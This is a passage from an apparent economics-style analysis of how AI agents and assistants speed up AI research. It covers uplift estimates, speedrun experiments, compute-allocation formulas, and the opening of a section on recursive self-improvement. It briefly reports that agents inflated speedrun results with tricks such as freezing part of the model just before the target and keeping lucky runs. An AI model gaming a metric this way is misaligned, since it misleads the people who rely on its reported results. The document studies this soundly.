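An uplift estimate depends heavily on σ if it starts from coding speed, but hardly at all if it starts from code output. If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free up most of their time. If extra code is very useful, they would spend most of their day on it, and a moderate gain in speed would be enough. The uplift is nearly 3 in both cases. This agreement is partly luck, because σ has almost no effect when code output rises about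 7.4-fold (e²), but matters for much larger or smaller increases.

Kwa finds it implausible that coding became more than 23 times as fast or that researchers now spend less than 17% of their time on it, so he estimates that σ is at least 0.5. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

The bigger doubt is whether eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code. In METR's early-2025 randomised trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task (between 1.22 and 2.57) when they could use AI. Dividing by 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift at σ = 1 to 2.1. If half of the remaining code were worthless, the uplift would be about 1.5. Kwa replies that wordier code can't explain most of the recent growth. Output per contributor was already 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI wrote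 most of the code, and it has more than tripled since.

AI may also help most with the least important code. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's range to 2.33–2.66, and his overall estimate is about 2.5. All of these figures depend on researchers dividing their time in the way that produces the most research. That is a strong assumption, since the developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

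Kwa defines an uplift of N as every researcher working N times faster, which avoids some of the duplication that extra staff would cause but leaves compute unchanged. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour, a value he takes from Ryan Greenblatt, an uplift of 2.83 makes the company's research only 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5.

### The improvements that agents can reach

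Task-based formulas describe people who get help. They say little about agents that look for improvements on their own, which is the case Cunningham and Shetty had in mind when they compared agents to apple-picking robots. Their model starts with a fixed set of possible improvements to some piece of software. People can eventually find all of them, but agents can find only a share h, the agents' reach. If a laboratory spends x_H on people and x_A on agents, who find improvements at rates r_H and r_A per unit of spending, the share still undiscovered is:

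remaining = h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers improvements that agents can find, which both agents and people look for. The second covers improvements that only people can find, so spending on agents doesn't reduce it.

Agents are the better buy at first if h times r_A is greater than r_H. As they use up what they can reach, each further dollar finds less, until a dollar spent on people finds just as much. The laboratory should then switch back to people. This happens when spending on agents reaches:

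x_A = (1/r_A) · ln[h·(r_A − r_H) / ((1−h)·r_H)]

Suppose agents can find 60% of the improvements and are ten times as productive per dollar as people, so that h = 0.6, r_H = 1 and r_A = 10. The threshold is ln(13.5)/10, or 0.26 units of spending. At that point 44% of the improvements remain undiscovered, and agents cannot find nine-tenths of those. People working alone would have needed 0.81 units to get as far, so the agents give the laboratory a one-time saving of 0.55 units.

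Two of these agents are not worth two people, because the returns to adding agents diminish faster than the returns to adding people. Agents find 56% of all the improvements with the first 0.26 units of the laboratory's spending, but only another 4% with the next 0.26. People would find 23% with the first 0.26 units and another 18% with the next. A second team of agents therefore adds about a fourteenth as much as the first, compared with about three-quarters for a second team of people. Even unlimited spending on these agents would be worth no more than 0.92 units spent on people.

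That maximum doesn't depend on how much work people have already done, because their past work appears in both terms of the equation and cancels when we compare the share remaining before and after the agents start. Earlier work by agents doesn't cancel, so a new agent will look weak when tested on software that other agents have already improved, even if it would have done just as well on a fresh problem.

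The model also implies that progress comes in bursts. Each new generation of agents quickly finds whatever has just come within reach, and then progress depends on how fast people work again. In the example, agents with a reach of 0.7 could cut the undiscovered share from 44% to 30% soon after their release. Total progress would probably be smoother, because new models come out often and people's discoveries give agents new things to improve. If agents' discoveries extend the next generation's reach enough, the bursts can continue without people.

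The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, gives some support to the idea that agents can advance a problem only so far. By April 2026, four of its records were credited to AI. One replaced slow loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2% of the time, and another merged two operations on the graphics chip and saved about 0.9%. The deepest human contribution, a new training method called Muon, saved 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Cunningham and Shetty loosely interpret the evidence to mean that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before stalling.

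Reach is hard to observe in advance, though, and in the model, people search without any sense of where the remaining improvements are. The model also leaves out limits on computing power and the help that agents give people. It is mainly useful for explaining why we can't multiply the results of an agent's short, impressive run by the number of agents.

### The budget at which people become the better buy

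In July 2026, METR turned this pattern into a measurement called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more with a smaller budget, and the person achieves more with a larger one. The horizon is higher than the point at which a laboratory should switch back to people. In the apple-picking example, agents and people have made equal total progress at 0.92 units, but the laboratory should have stopped paying for agents at 0.26.

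METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, where contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two over 82 successive records. To estimate the human effort involved, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. Together, the six took about 140 hours and made training 9.8% faster. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. The result was about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

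This estimate is probably too low. It leaves out the work behind published ideas that contributors borrowed. One of the two also reported spending about 500 hours on thinking and discussion across 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours counted for each of the six.

METR then ran six agents on the version from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 each over five days. Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Contributors had spent far less, at $3,000–4,000 each on computing for all their records. METR thinks a better setup would cut the agents' costs substantially but hardly change how much they found.

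Many apparent gains disappeared when METR ran the agents' programs again. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will partly select for luck. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizon was $0. The other four runs had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

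The speedrun's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be worth adopting. Some of the rest came from tricks such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target. The maintainer called GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data "the coolest one", but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs".

A 1% gain takes 16 hours of human work, so Opus 4.8's gain was worth 24 hours. A person working full-time would put in 40 hours over the same five days, which makes the agent equivalent to about 0.6 of a full-time researcher, or 0.36 if we count only the part of the gain that could be adopted. The same agent would contribute less in a second week because it would start from the version it had already improved.

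The horizon depends strongly on the price of human work:

| Cost of a 1% gain by people | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the price of human labour changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. The agents find several small gains early and then level off, so changing the slope of the human line greatly shifts the point where the two curves cross. The size of the agent's gain is a more robust result than the horizon, because it is about 1.5% regardless of the price of human labour.

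The study tested agents only on their own, but laboratories mostly use them alongside people. METR did not measure how well a person with an agent would do on the same problem.

### Newer models

METR's runs also left out the strongest models of the summer, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) includes several of them in its 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest, where the aim is to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. The agents had no internet access and started at 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600.

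| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5 removed about twice as many steps as Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's study. Fable 5 made about half of its progress on the first day and the rest over the following week or so. Its progress slowed, but did not stop as abruptly as the apple-picking model suggests.

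These scores are not comparable with METR's 1.5%. Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by 8% here, partly because it started from a version with many possible improvements left, including ones that people had already made. METR's agents started close to the best existing version. Nobody has published an expenditure horizon for Fable 5. If it also found twice as much as Opus 4.8 in METR's test, it would gain about 3%, which would cost roughly $7,500 in human labour to achieve.

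The order of models with similar scores means little, because two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run of each. The large gaps between models are more informative. Almost all the models had similar ideas, but the best ones ran better experiments. They repeated tests with borderline results, went back to rejected ideas when other parts of the program had changed, and removed old improvements that no longer helped. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

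How agents compare with people can also change within months. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that agents running Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had beaten the human record on the same contest, with 2,930 steps against 2,990. The agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. By August the human record was 330 steps lower than the agents' May result. This fits a pattern in which agents lead for a while before people overtake them, although the human contributors may well have used AI too.

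Success also varies a lot between problems. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compared agents' designs with the best human methods on six machine-learning tasks. Agents matched or beat the human method in ten of 72 combinations of agent, task and reference material, and eight of those ten were on one task, classifying emotions in text. On two other tasks, even the best agent was far behind. A conversion rate measured on one problem therefore can't be applied to a whole research programme.

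### Open-ended research

Contests like these have a single score that a computer can check in minutes. So does autoresearch, an experiment from March 2026 in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve the training program for a small language model. Over about two days, the agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by 11%. Karpathy had missed all of these improvements when he tuned the program by hand. Most were adjustments to existing settings, and he considered the gains real but not "novel, ground-breaking" research.

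How much human labour that 11% gain is worth depends on how thoroughly people had already searched for improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a 1% gain cost about $200 of labour early on, when contributors could borrow known techniques, and about $2,500 later. At those prices, an 11% gain would be worth between $2,200 and $27,500. This range is only illustrative, because Karpathy's program is a different one and neither price strictly applies to it.

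Karpathy concluded that researchers should remove themselves from the process wherever a result is easy to measure. He did not expect the same success elsewhere. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he said, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of softer work. It uses "shadow evaluations", in which an agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the result. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the agent's answer as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

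They ran this test on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's input data has changed. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

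The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the human researchers' early ideas, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent stopped exploring after five of its planned 42 hours. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

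Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so more money would probably not have helped. This is a problem for any conversion that scales the number of researchers with spending or the number of instances, because ten copies of an agent that abandons a good idea after a weak test may well all abandon it.

In the task formula, the agents could do the engineering share of a research project but not the rest. If engineering takes half of the time, an agent that does it instantly makes the researcher at most twice as fast, provided the researcher supplies the judgement. The same agent working alone produces a paper that no conference would accept. The authors found a few minor results interesting, so its output had some value, but far less than the agent adds when it works with a researcher.

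Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. The core team also says it considers imminent runaway self-improvement unlikely, which might have influenced the design. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in many of the same ways when one of the tests was repeated with it, although it used up its budget in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

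Tests from October 2026 suggest that the gap had narrowed, at least for well-defined work. In *RSI Arena*, a model that GPT-6 Astra post-trained closed a median of 76% of the gap to one trained by Nvidia's engineers, across 12 benchmarks. The agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) did more open-ended work, choosing their own questions and writing five papers. Two AI reviewers gave the papers average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty, and mostly judged them good enough for a workshop but not for a main conference. AI reviewers are a weaker check than researchers who wrote a competing paper, so these scores don't show whether agents had improved since the shadow evaluations.

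### The model laboratory's agents

The help that AI gives the model laboratory's researchers is the easier part to convert. At Kwa's estimated uplift of 2.5, the laboratory's 1,000 researchers supply 2,500 researcher-equivalents.

A different calculation applies to the agents that work alone. Suppose the laboratory has 50 separate problems with a score that a computer can check with little compute. Each new model advances each problem by as much as a researcher would in a month, or 160 hours, and then stalls. With four new models a year, the agents contribute 32,000 hours, which is 16 researcher-years. If each advance were instead worth 24 hours, the figure METR measured for Opus 4.8, they would contribute 2.4 researcher-years. Running 10,000 instances instead of 1,000 makes almost no difference, as long as there are enough to cover every problem.

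The agents' contribution grows with the number of problems. If the laboratory could break its research into 5,000 such problems, the agents would supply 1,600 researcher-years a year, more than its human staff did without AI. A forecaster would therefore learn more from a list of the laboratory's research problems that notes how easily it can check progress on each than from the number of agents it runs.

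Adding the two contributions can count some work twice. Kwa's uplift estimate is based on all the code that Anthropic's contributors merged, including code from agents that worked for hours without help. A laboratory that measures uplift this way should add the agents' separate contribution only for work that its code figures don't already include.

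## How to divide compute between AI researchers and experiments

In these calculations, running agents did not reduce the compute available for the model laboratory's experiments. In practice, agents and experiments share the same chips, so each agent the laboratory adds gives it more ideas but less compute for testing them. Human researchers compete with experiments for money rather than for chips.

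Models of AI research mostly leave out the choice of how to divide compute between AI researchers and experiments. Whitfill and Wu give each a separate amount of compute and hold both amounts fixed while algorithms improve. Tadepalli models only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves the division of compute among different uses to future research.

### When an instance is worth its compute

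Suppose H people work alongside N AI instances, and each instance does the work of one researcher using c units of compute. The laboratory wants as much research effort as possible from a fixed total:

maximise R = F(E, H + N), subject to E + cN = K

Here F is the production function and K is the compute available for research. The first instance adds the marginal product of labour and takes away c times the marginal product of experiments, so it is worth running if:

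c < marginal product of labour / marginal product of experiments

Before the laboratory runs any AI, the right-hand side of the Cobb-Douglas formula is (1−γ)/γ · K/H. With equal exponents, 100 units of compute and 1,000 people, this equals 0.1. One more researcher would then raise research effort by 0.05%, and one more unit of compute would raise it by 0.5%. Running an AI instance therefore increases research effort only if the instance uses less than a tenth of a unit of compute.

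This break-even value depends on γ but not on σ, as long as the formula measures both inputs relative to their starting values. With OpenAI's reported budget for 2024, where γ is 0.59, the break-even value is 0.07. At the model laboratory's prices, 0.07 units of compute cost $700,000 a year, which is what it pays a person. The two amounts match because a laboratory that has divided its budget well gets the same research from the last dollar of pay as from the last dollar of compute. AI labour therefore becomes worthwhile once its compute costs less than a human researcher.

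Laboratories with a lot of compute per person reach this point first. If the model laboratory had 1,000 units of compute instead of 100, its experiments would be less scarce, and with equal exponents it could usefully run instances that each use up to one unit.

### How many instances to run

Once c is below the break-even value, the laboratory should add instances until the last one contributes as much as the experiments it displaces. Adding cH to both sides of the constraint makes this easy to solve:

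E + c(H + N) = K + cH

It is as if the laboratory had K + cH units of compute and had to buy all its labour with them, including its people. The Cobb-Douglas rule for dividing a budget then applies to the larger total, which gives:

E = γ(K + cH)

N = (1−γ)K/c − γH

At c = 0.01 and equal exponents, the total is 110 units, with 55 for experiments and 55 for labour. The 55 units of labour are equivalent to 5,500 researchers, of whom 1,000 are people and 4,500 are AI instances. Experiments fall to 0.55 times their starting level and labour rises to 5.5 times its starting level, so research effort is (0.55 × 5.5)^0.5, or 1.74.

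| Compute per instance (c) | AI instances | Units left for experiments | Research effort | Pace at λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 75 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 60 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 4,500 | 55 | 1.74 | 1.51 |
| 0.001 | 49,500 | 50.5 | 5.05 | 3.37 |

The gain is small at first. When c is half the break-even value, the laboratory gives up a quarter of its experiments for 6% more research effort. Once c is far below break-even, each further tenfold fall roughly triples research effort, because the laboratory gets ten times the labour for the same compute and gives up few additional experiments.

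Companies' published wage and compute bills imply a γ between about 0.6 and 0.9, so assuming equal exponents makes AI labour look more valuable than those bills suggest. The agents in METR's speedrun tests mostly spent 70–90% of their budgets on experiments, which would also imply a high γ if they divided the money well.

| Weight on experiments (γ) | Break-even c | Research effort at c = 0.01 | Research effort at c = 0.001 |
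|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.74 | 5.05 |
| 0.59 | 0.07 | 1.44 | 3.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | 1.06 | 1.54 |

At γ = 0.8, AI researchers that cost a seventh as much as people (c = 0.01) add only 6% to research effort, so a forecaster who is confident that AI labour is cheap can still be badly wrong about how much it helps.

### When labour gets cheaper still

Under Cobb-Douglas, AI labour's share of compute settles at 1−γ as c falls. Other values of σ give different results, which are easiest to see in a laboratory with no human staff. For a CES function, the ratio of the two marginal products is (1−γ)/γ · (E/N)^(1/σ). The best split makes this ratio equal to c, and rearranging gives:

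cN/E = ((1−γ)/γ)^σ · c^(1−σ)

The left-hand side is the laboratory's compute for thinking divided by its compute for experiments. The equation is the earlier formula for the wage and compute bills, with c in place of the relative wage. As AI labour needs less compute per unit, its share of total compute falls if σ is below 1, stays the same if σ is 1, and rises if σ is above 1.

When c falls, the laboratory can run the same instances on less compute, but it also has a reason to run more of them. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, extra instances soon have little to do, and the laboratory should give most of the compute it saves to experiments. If it is a good substitute, the laboratory should run so many more instances that experiments get less compute than before.

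In the next table, K is 100 and γ is 0.5. There is no starting workforce to use as a baseline, so the formula uses the raw numbers of units and instances, which assumes that the two inputs are in balance at one instance per unit of experiments. A different balance point would change the numbers but not the direction in which the shares move.

| σ | AI share of compute at c = 0.01 | Output | AI share of compute at c = 0.001 | Output |
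|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 165 | 3% | 188 |
| 1 | 50% | 500 | 50% | 1,581 |
| 2 | 99% | 2,525 | 99.9% | 25,025 |

At σ = 0.5, output can't exceed 200 even if AI labour needs no compute, so a tenfold fall in the compute needed per unit of AI labour adds only 14%. Under Cobb-Douglas, the same fall more than triples output. A bad split also reduces output more when σ is low. If the laboratory with σ = 0.5 kept half its compute for AI labour, its output would be about 100 instead of 188 at c = 0.001.

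Human staff complicate the pattern because AI's share of compute starts at zero and has to rise at first, whatever σ is. In the model laboratory, with 1,000 people, σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the share peaks at 17% when c is about 0.017, then declines as c falls further. At c = 0.01, the laboratory runs about 1,640 AI instances and research effort is 1.27 times its starting level. At c = 0.001, it runs about 8,200 instances and research effort is 1.67 times the starting level.

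A rising share is therefore weak evidence that σ is above 1. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. This growth could simply reflect a low starting point.

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ lie on opposite sides of 1, so they don't show whether the share of compute going to AI researchers will rise or fall. Laboratories could estimate σ from their own records. Suppose c falls tenfold and the ratio of thinking compute to experiment compute falls from 0.2 to 0.1, counting each human researcher as c units of thinking compute. Then 1−σ is log 2 / log 10, or 0.30, and σ is 0.70. This calculation doesn't require guessing salaries or hiring costs, but c has to refer to instances that do the same work throughout.

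### When AI can do only part of the work

In Tadepalli's model, AI can do only some research tasks, and people concentrate on the rest. Total labour is still H + N if AI can do at least a share N/(H+N) of the tasks, because the laboratory can then spread its effort evenly over all of them. If AI can do only a smaller share, total labour is less than H + N.

The 4,500 instances at c = 0.01 are worth 4,500 people only if AI can do 82% of research tasks, and the 49,500 instances at c = 0.001 are worth 49,500 people only if it can do 98%.

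If AI can do only half of the tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61 (the value Tadepalli uses), and labour and experiments have equal exponents, the best split depends on c, the compute each instance uses. At c = 0.01, it is best to run about 2,600 instances, which leaves 74 units of compute for experiments and raises research effort to 1.49 times its starting level. At c = 0.001, it is best to run about 14,000 instances, which leaves 86 units and raises research effort to 1.97 times its starting level, compared with 5.05 times if AI could do every task.

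AI's share of compute falls from 26% to 14% between these two cases, even though σ between labour and experiments is 1 in both. So a falling share could mean that either experiments or people are hard to replace. To tell which, a laboratory would have to know whether it has more finished experiments than people can interpret, or more planned experiments than its chips can run.

### Differences from hiring people

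AI labour draws on the compute budget instead of a separate wage budget, so additional compute is more valuable. If the model laboratory has only its 1,000 people and its compute grows fourfold, research effort doubles under Cobb-Douglas with equal exponents. If it can also use some of its compute to run instances at c = 0.01, research effort rises 3.7-fold, from 1.74 to 6.48 times the starting level. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so this difference could matter as much as a large fall in c.

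A laboratory could spend its researchers' pay on compute instead. At c = 0.01, an instance costs the model laboratory $100,000 a year, a seventh of a researcher's pay. If instances were perfect substitutes for researchers, the laboratory could dismiss its staff, rent 70 more units of compute and reach 2.7 times its original research effort instead of 1.74. Real laboratories have continued to hire, which suggests either that AI can't yet do the whole job or that c for a full replacement is still much higher than 0.01.

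A laboratory can change its number of AI instances within hours, whereas recruiting people takes months. It can run many agents while it plans a project, then stop most of them to free chips for a large experiment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes compute moving almost as quickly after the company restricted work on its Astra models to more secure computers on August 7. In the following week, chip capacity for Astra in the training work analysed fell by 59%, but capacity for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. That compute moved between experiments on different models, not from experiments to AI workers, but it suggests that chips don't stay idle for long. Total compute changes much more slowly because companies order most of it a year or more ahead.

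A laboratory also has to choose between running many instances of a weaker model and fewer instances of a stronger one. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the cost of running the best models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of any fixed level of performance falls. Suppose the model laboratory can replace its standard AI with a stronger model that uses five times the compute and does four times the work. The stronger model uses 0.0125 units of compute per researcher-equivalent instead of 0.01, so the laboratory would run 875 instances instead of 4,500, and research effort would be 1.59 instead of 1.74.

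The model that uses less compute does better in that comparison, but the comparison measures only the quantity of work. If the stronger model also chose better experiments, it would get more out of the 56 units left for experiments. An improvement of just over 9% in the value of the whole research programme would make it the better choice. Running fewer instances should also reduce duplication. In practice, a laboratory would probably use strong models to choose and interpret experiments and low-compute models to write the code, and c would then be an average over the two.

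### Training runs and paying customers

A company's AI researchers and experiments also compete with two other uses of compute, training the final version of each model and serving customers. With T for final training and S for serving customers, the full constraint is:

E + cN + T + S = total compute

K is the compute that remains after T and S. If T and S took another 20 of the model laboratory's 100 units, its best choice at c = 0.01 would be to run 3,500 instances and use 45 units for experiments, and research effort would drop from 1.74 to 1.42.

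Final training takes a smaller share of R&D compute spending than people often assume. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

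| Company | Period of spending | Compute for research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from others what works. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is very uncertain. Without that model, the share would be about 12%.

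These shares look very different from the one-to-three ratio of research to training compute in Whitfill and Wu's regression. By Denain and Wu's definition, everything other than final training cost about nine times as much as the final runs. The choice of definition changes the estimated number of near-frontier experiments that OpenAI could run in 2024 by a factor of almost 30.

Spending shares also overstate how much computation went into experiments, because chips sit idle between test runs, after failed jobs and while people debug, but stay busy during a final run. AI labour could reduce this idle time by fixing bugs and starting the next job sooner, which would raise E without new chips.

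Research has taken a growing share of Anthropic's compute, while sales have grown even faster. According to Tom's Hardware, serving customers accounted for at most 44% of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Training, research and internal use rose from at least 51% to at least 66% of the bill, while revenue grew 14-fold. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Research was therefore 60% of the two combined, which is between the 51% and 66% from Tom's Hardware.

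Customers could still take a larger share in future, which would reduce K. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

None of these sources separates the compute that runs AI researchers from the compute that runs experiments, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split. So nobody outside a laboratory can check whether it divides compute as the formulas recommend.

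*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports discussions with eight AI researchers and engineers about how far AI could take over their work. Three of them thought a shortage of compute could hold back automation, and that if AI workers needed a lot of compute, laboratories might prefer to use any spare compute for experiments and larger models. In the formulas, this would mean that c stays above the break-even value even after AI can do the work.

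### How fast AI performance gets cheaper

The cost of AI performance has fallen quickly since then. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill. The estimate for each score is based on the cheapest model that can reach it, and includes the cost of all the text the model processes or writes.

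Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a PhD-level science exam. In January 2025, scoring 75% with an OpenAI model cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model achieved the same score for about 0.04 cents per question. The cost fell more than 700-fold, much faster than the average rate, which would have reduced it about 47-fold in 18 months.

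How fast the cost falls also varies with the task and with how long AI has been able to do it. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the Epoch AI report, reports that the cost falls by 39–43% a quarter for games and 50–52% for mathematics. Across the five benchmarks, the cost of a given score falls by an average of 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first reaches it, but by 32% a quarter (less than fivefold a year) two years later. *The Price of Progress* cites separate estimates that the cost falls 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold for another.

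These are falls in price, while c measures how much experiment compute an instance displaces. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of both thinking and experiments, so c stays the same. Lower profit margins also reduce the price to customers without changing c. According to Pplware, the price of computing fell about 1.5-fold a year between 1940 and 2001. If it is still falling at that rate and margins are stable, a 13-fold fall in price implies roughly a ninefold fall in c.

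Newer chips may also reduce c, because they are especially good at running models. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If experiments depend on ordinary computing capacity, the new hardware reduced c by a factor of about 1.8. The factor would be smaller for experiments that run models a lot, as much of today's reinforcement learning does.

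The next table shows how different rates would affect the model laboratory if c starts at the break-even value of 0.1, the weights are equal and total compute stays constant. The slowest rate is Tadepalli's estimate of growth in AI efficiency, the middle one is the fall in price two years after a model first reaches a score, and the fastest is Epoch AI's average.

| Annual fall in c | After one year, σ = 0.5 | After one year, σ = 1 | After two years, σ = 0.5 | After two years, σ = 1 |
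|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| 4.7-fold | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.42 | 2.46 |
| 13-fold | 1.32 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 6.54 |

After two years, the fastest rate gives 4.5 times as much research effort as the slowest if σ is 1, but only 1.5 times as much if σ is 0.5. Better data on the cost of AI labour would therefore improve a forecast far more if labour can replace experiments fairly easily.

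Benchmarks are only a rough guide to research work. Epoch AI warns that developers may train models specifically for these tests, and that a good score isn't the same as useful work. Its method also assumes that users always switch to the cheapest adequate model. A laboratory that always runs its newest and strongest model gets better work over time, but its cost per instance may not fall.

### Common mistakes

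Forecasts sometimes count all of a laboratory's compute twice, once for the AI instances it could run and again for experiments. At c = 0.01, the model laboratory's 100 units could run 10,000 instances. Adding these to the 1,000 people while leaving all 100 units for experiments gives a research effort of 3.32, but the laboratory can reach only 1.74.

Counting compute twice overstates research effort by at most a factor of two. The laboratory could always run half of those instances on half of its compute and use the other half for experiments. In all the formulas here, doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so this split gives at least half of the double-counted figure. At λ = 0.75, the pace of progress is therefore overstated by at most a factor of 1.68. A wrong value of γ or σ can cause a much larger error.

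Using customer prices as internal costs leads to the opposite error. Suppose an AI researcher would cost a customer $700,000 a year. Dividing that by the model laboratory's $10 million per unit gives a c of 0.07, and the best split then raises research effort by less than 2%. But if customers pay 6.8 times the cost of serving them, as Anthropic's did on average in the first half of 2026, the compute costs about $103,000, so the true c is about 0.01 and the gain is 72%. OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at customer prices, so dividing its figures by the rental price of chips would overstate how much compute the agents use.

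When chips are scarce, an internal agent displaces a paying customer, so the customer price matters for deciding how much compute to keep for research, or whether to hire a person instead. It does not affect how to split research compute between agents and experiments, because an experiment displaces a paying customer too. The error comes from valuing the agent's compute at the customer price and the experiment's compute at the rental price.

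Another mistake is to count the compute an instance uses for thinking but not the compute its experiments need. In the model laboratory, each person started with 0.1 units of experiment compute. With equal exponents, the best split leaves each person or instance 0.01 units at c = 0.01 and 0.001 units at c = 0.001. Using the Cobb-Douglas formula in the second case means assuming that researchers remain useful with a hundredth of their former experiment compute, which nobody has tested.

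If they need more than that, the laboratory can run far fewer instances. Suppose every researcher, human or AI, needs at least 0.05 units for experiments, half of what the staff had at first. Each instance then uses 0.06 units, including 0.01 for thinking. The human researchers need 50 units for their own experiments, and the remaining 50 support 833 instances instead of 4,500. Even if thinking used no compute, the laboratory could run only 1,000.

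OpenAI's records suggest that demand for experiments rises with AI labour. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and the increase followed the spread of coding agents. But OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over the same period, and the company did not report the experiments' size, so its figures can't be used to estimate how much experiment compute an additional agent needs.

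## When research makes AI labour cheaper

So far, c, the compute needed to supply one researcher-equivalent, has fallen for reasons outside the model laboratory. When the laboratory does AI research, its own results cause part of the fall. Suppose it cannot buy more chips, but its researchers find an improvement, such as a more efficient model design, that lowers c. The same inference compute then supplies more researcher-equivalents, and the larger workforce does more research, which improves the software again.

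People often call this loop recursive self-improvement, though METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) warns that they define the term very differently. The narrower question here is whether each round comes faster than the last when the laboratory adds no chips or people. If it does, many writers call the result a software intelligence explosion.

### The feedback condition

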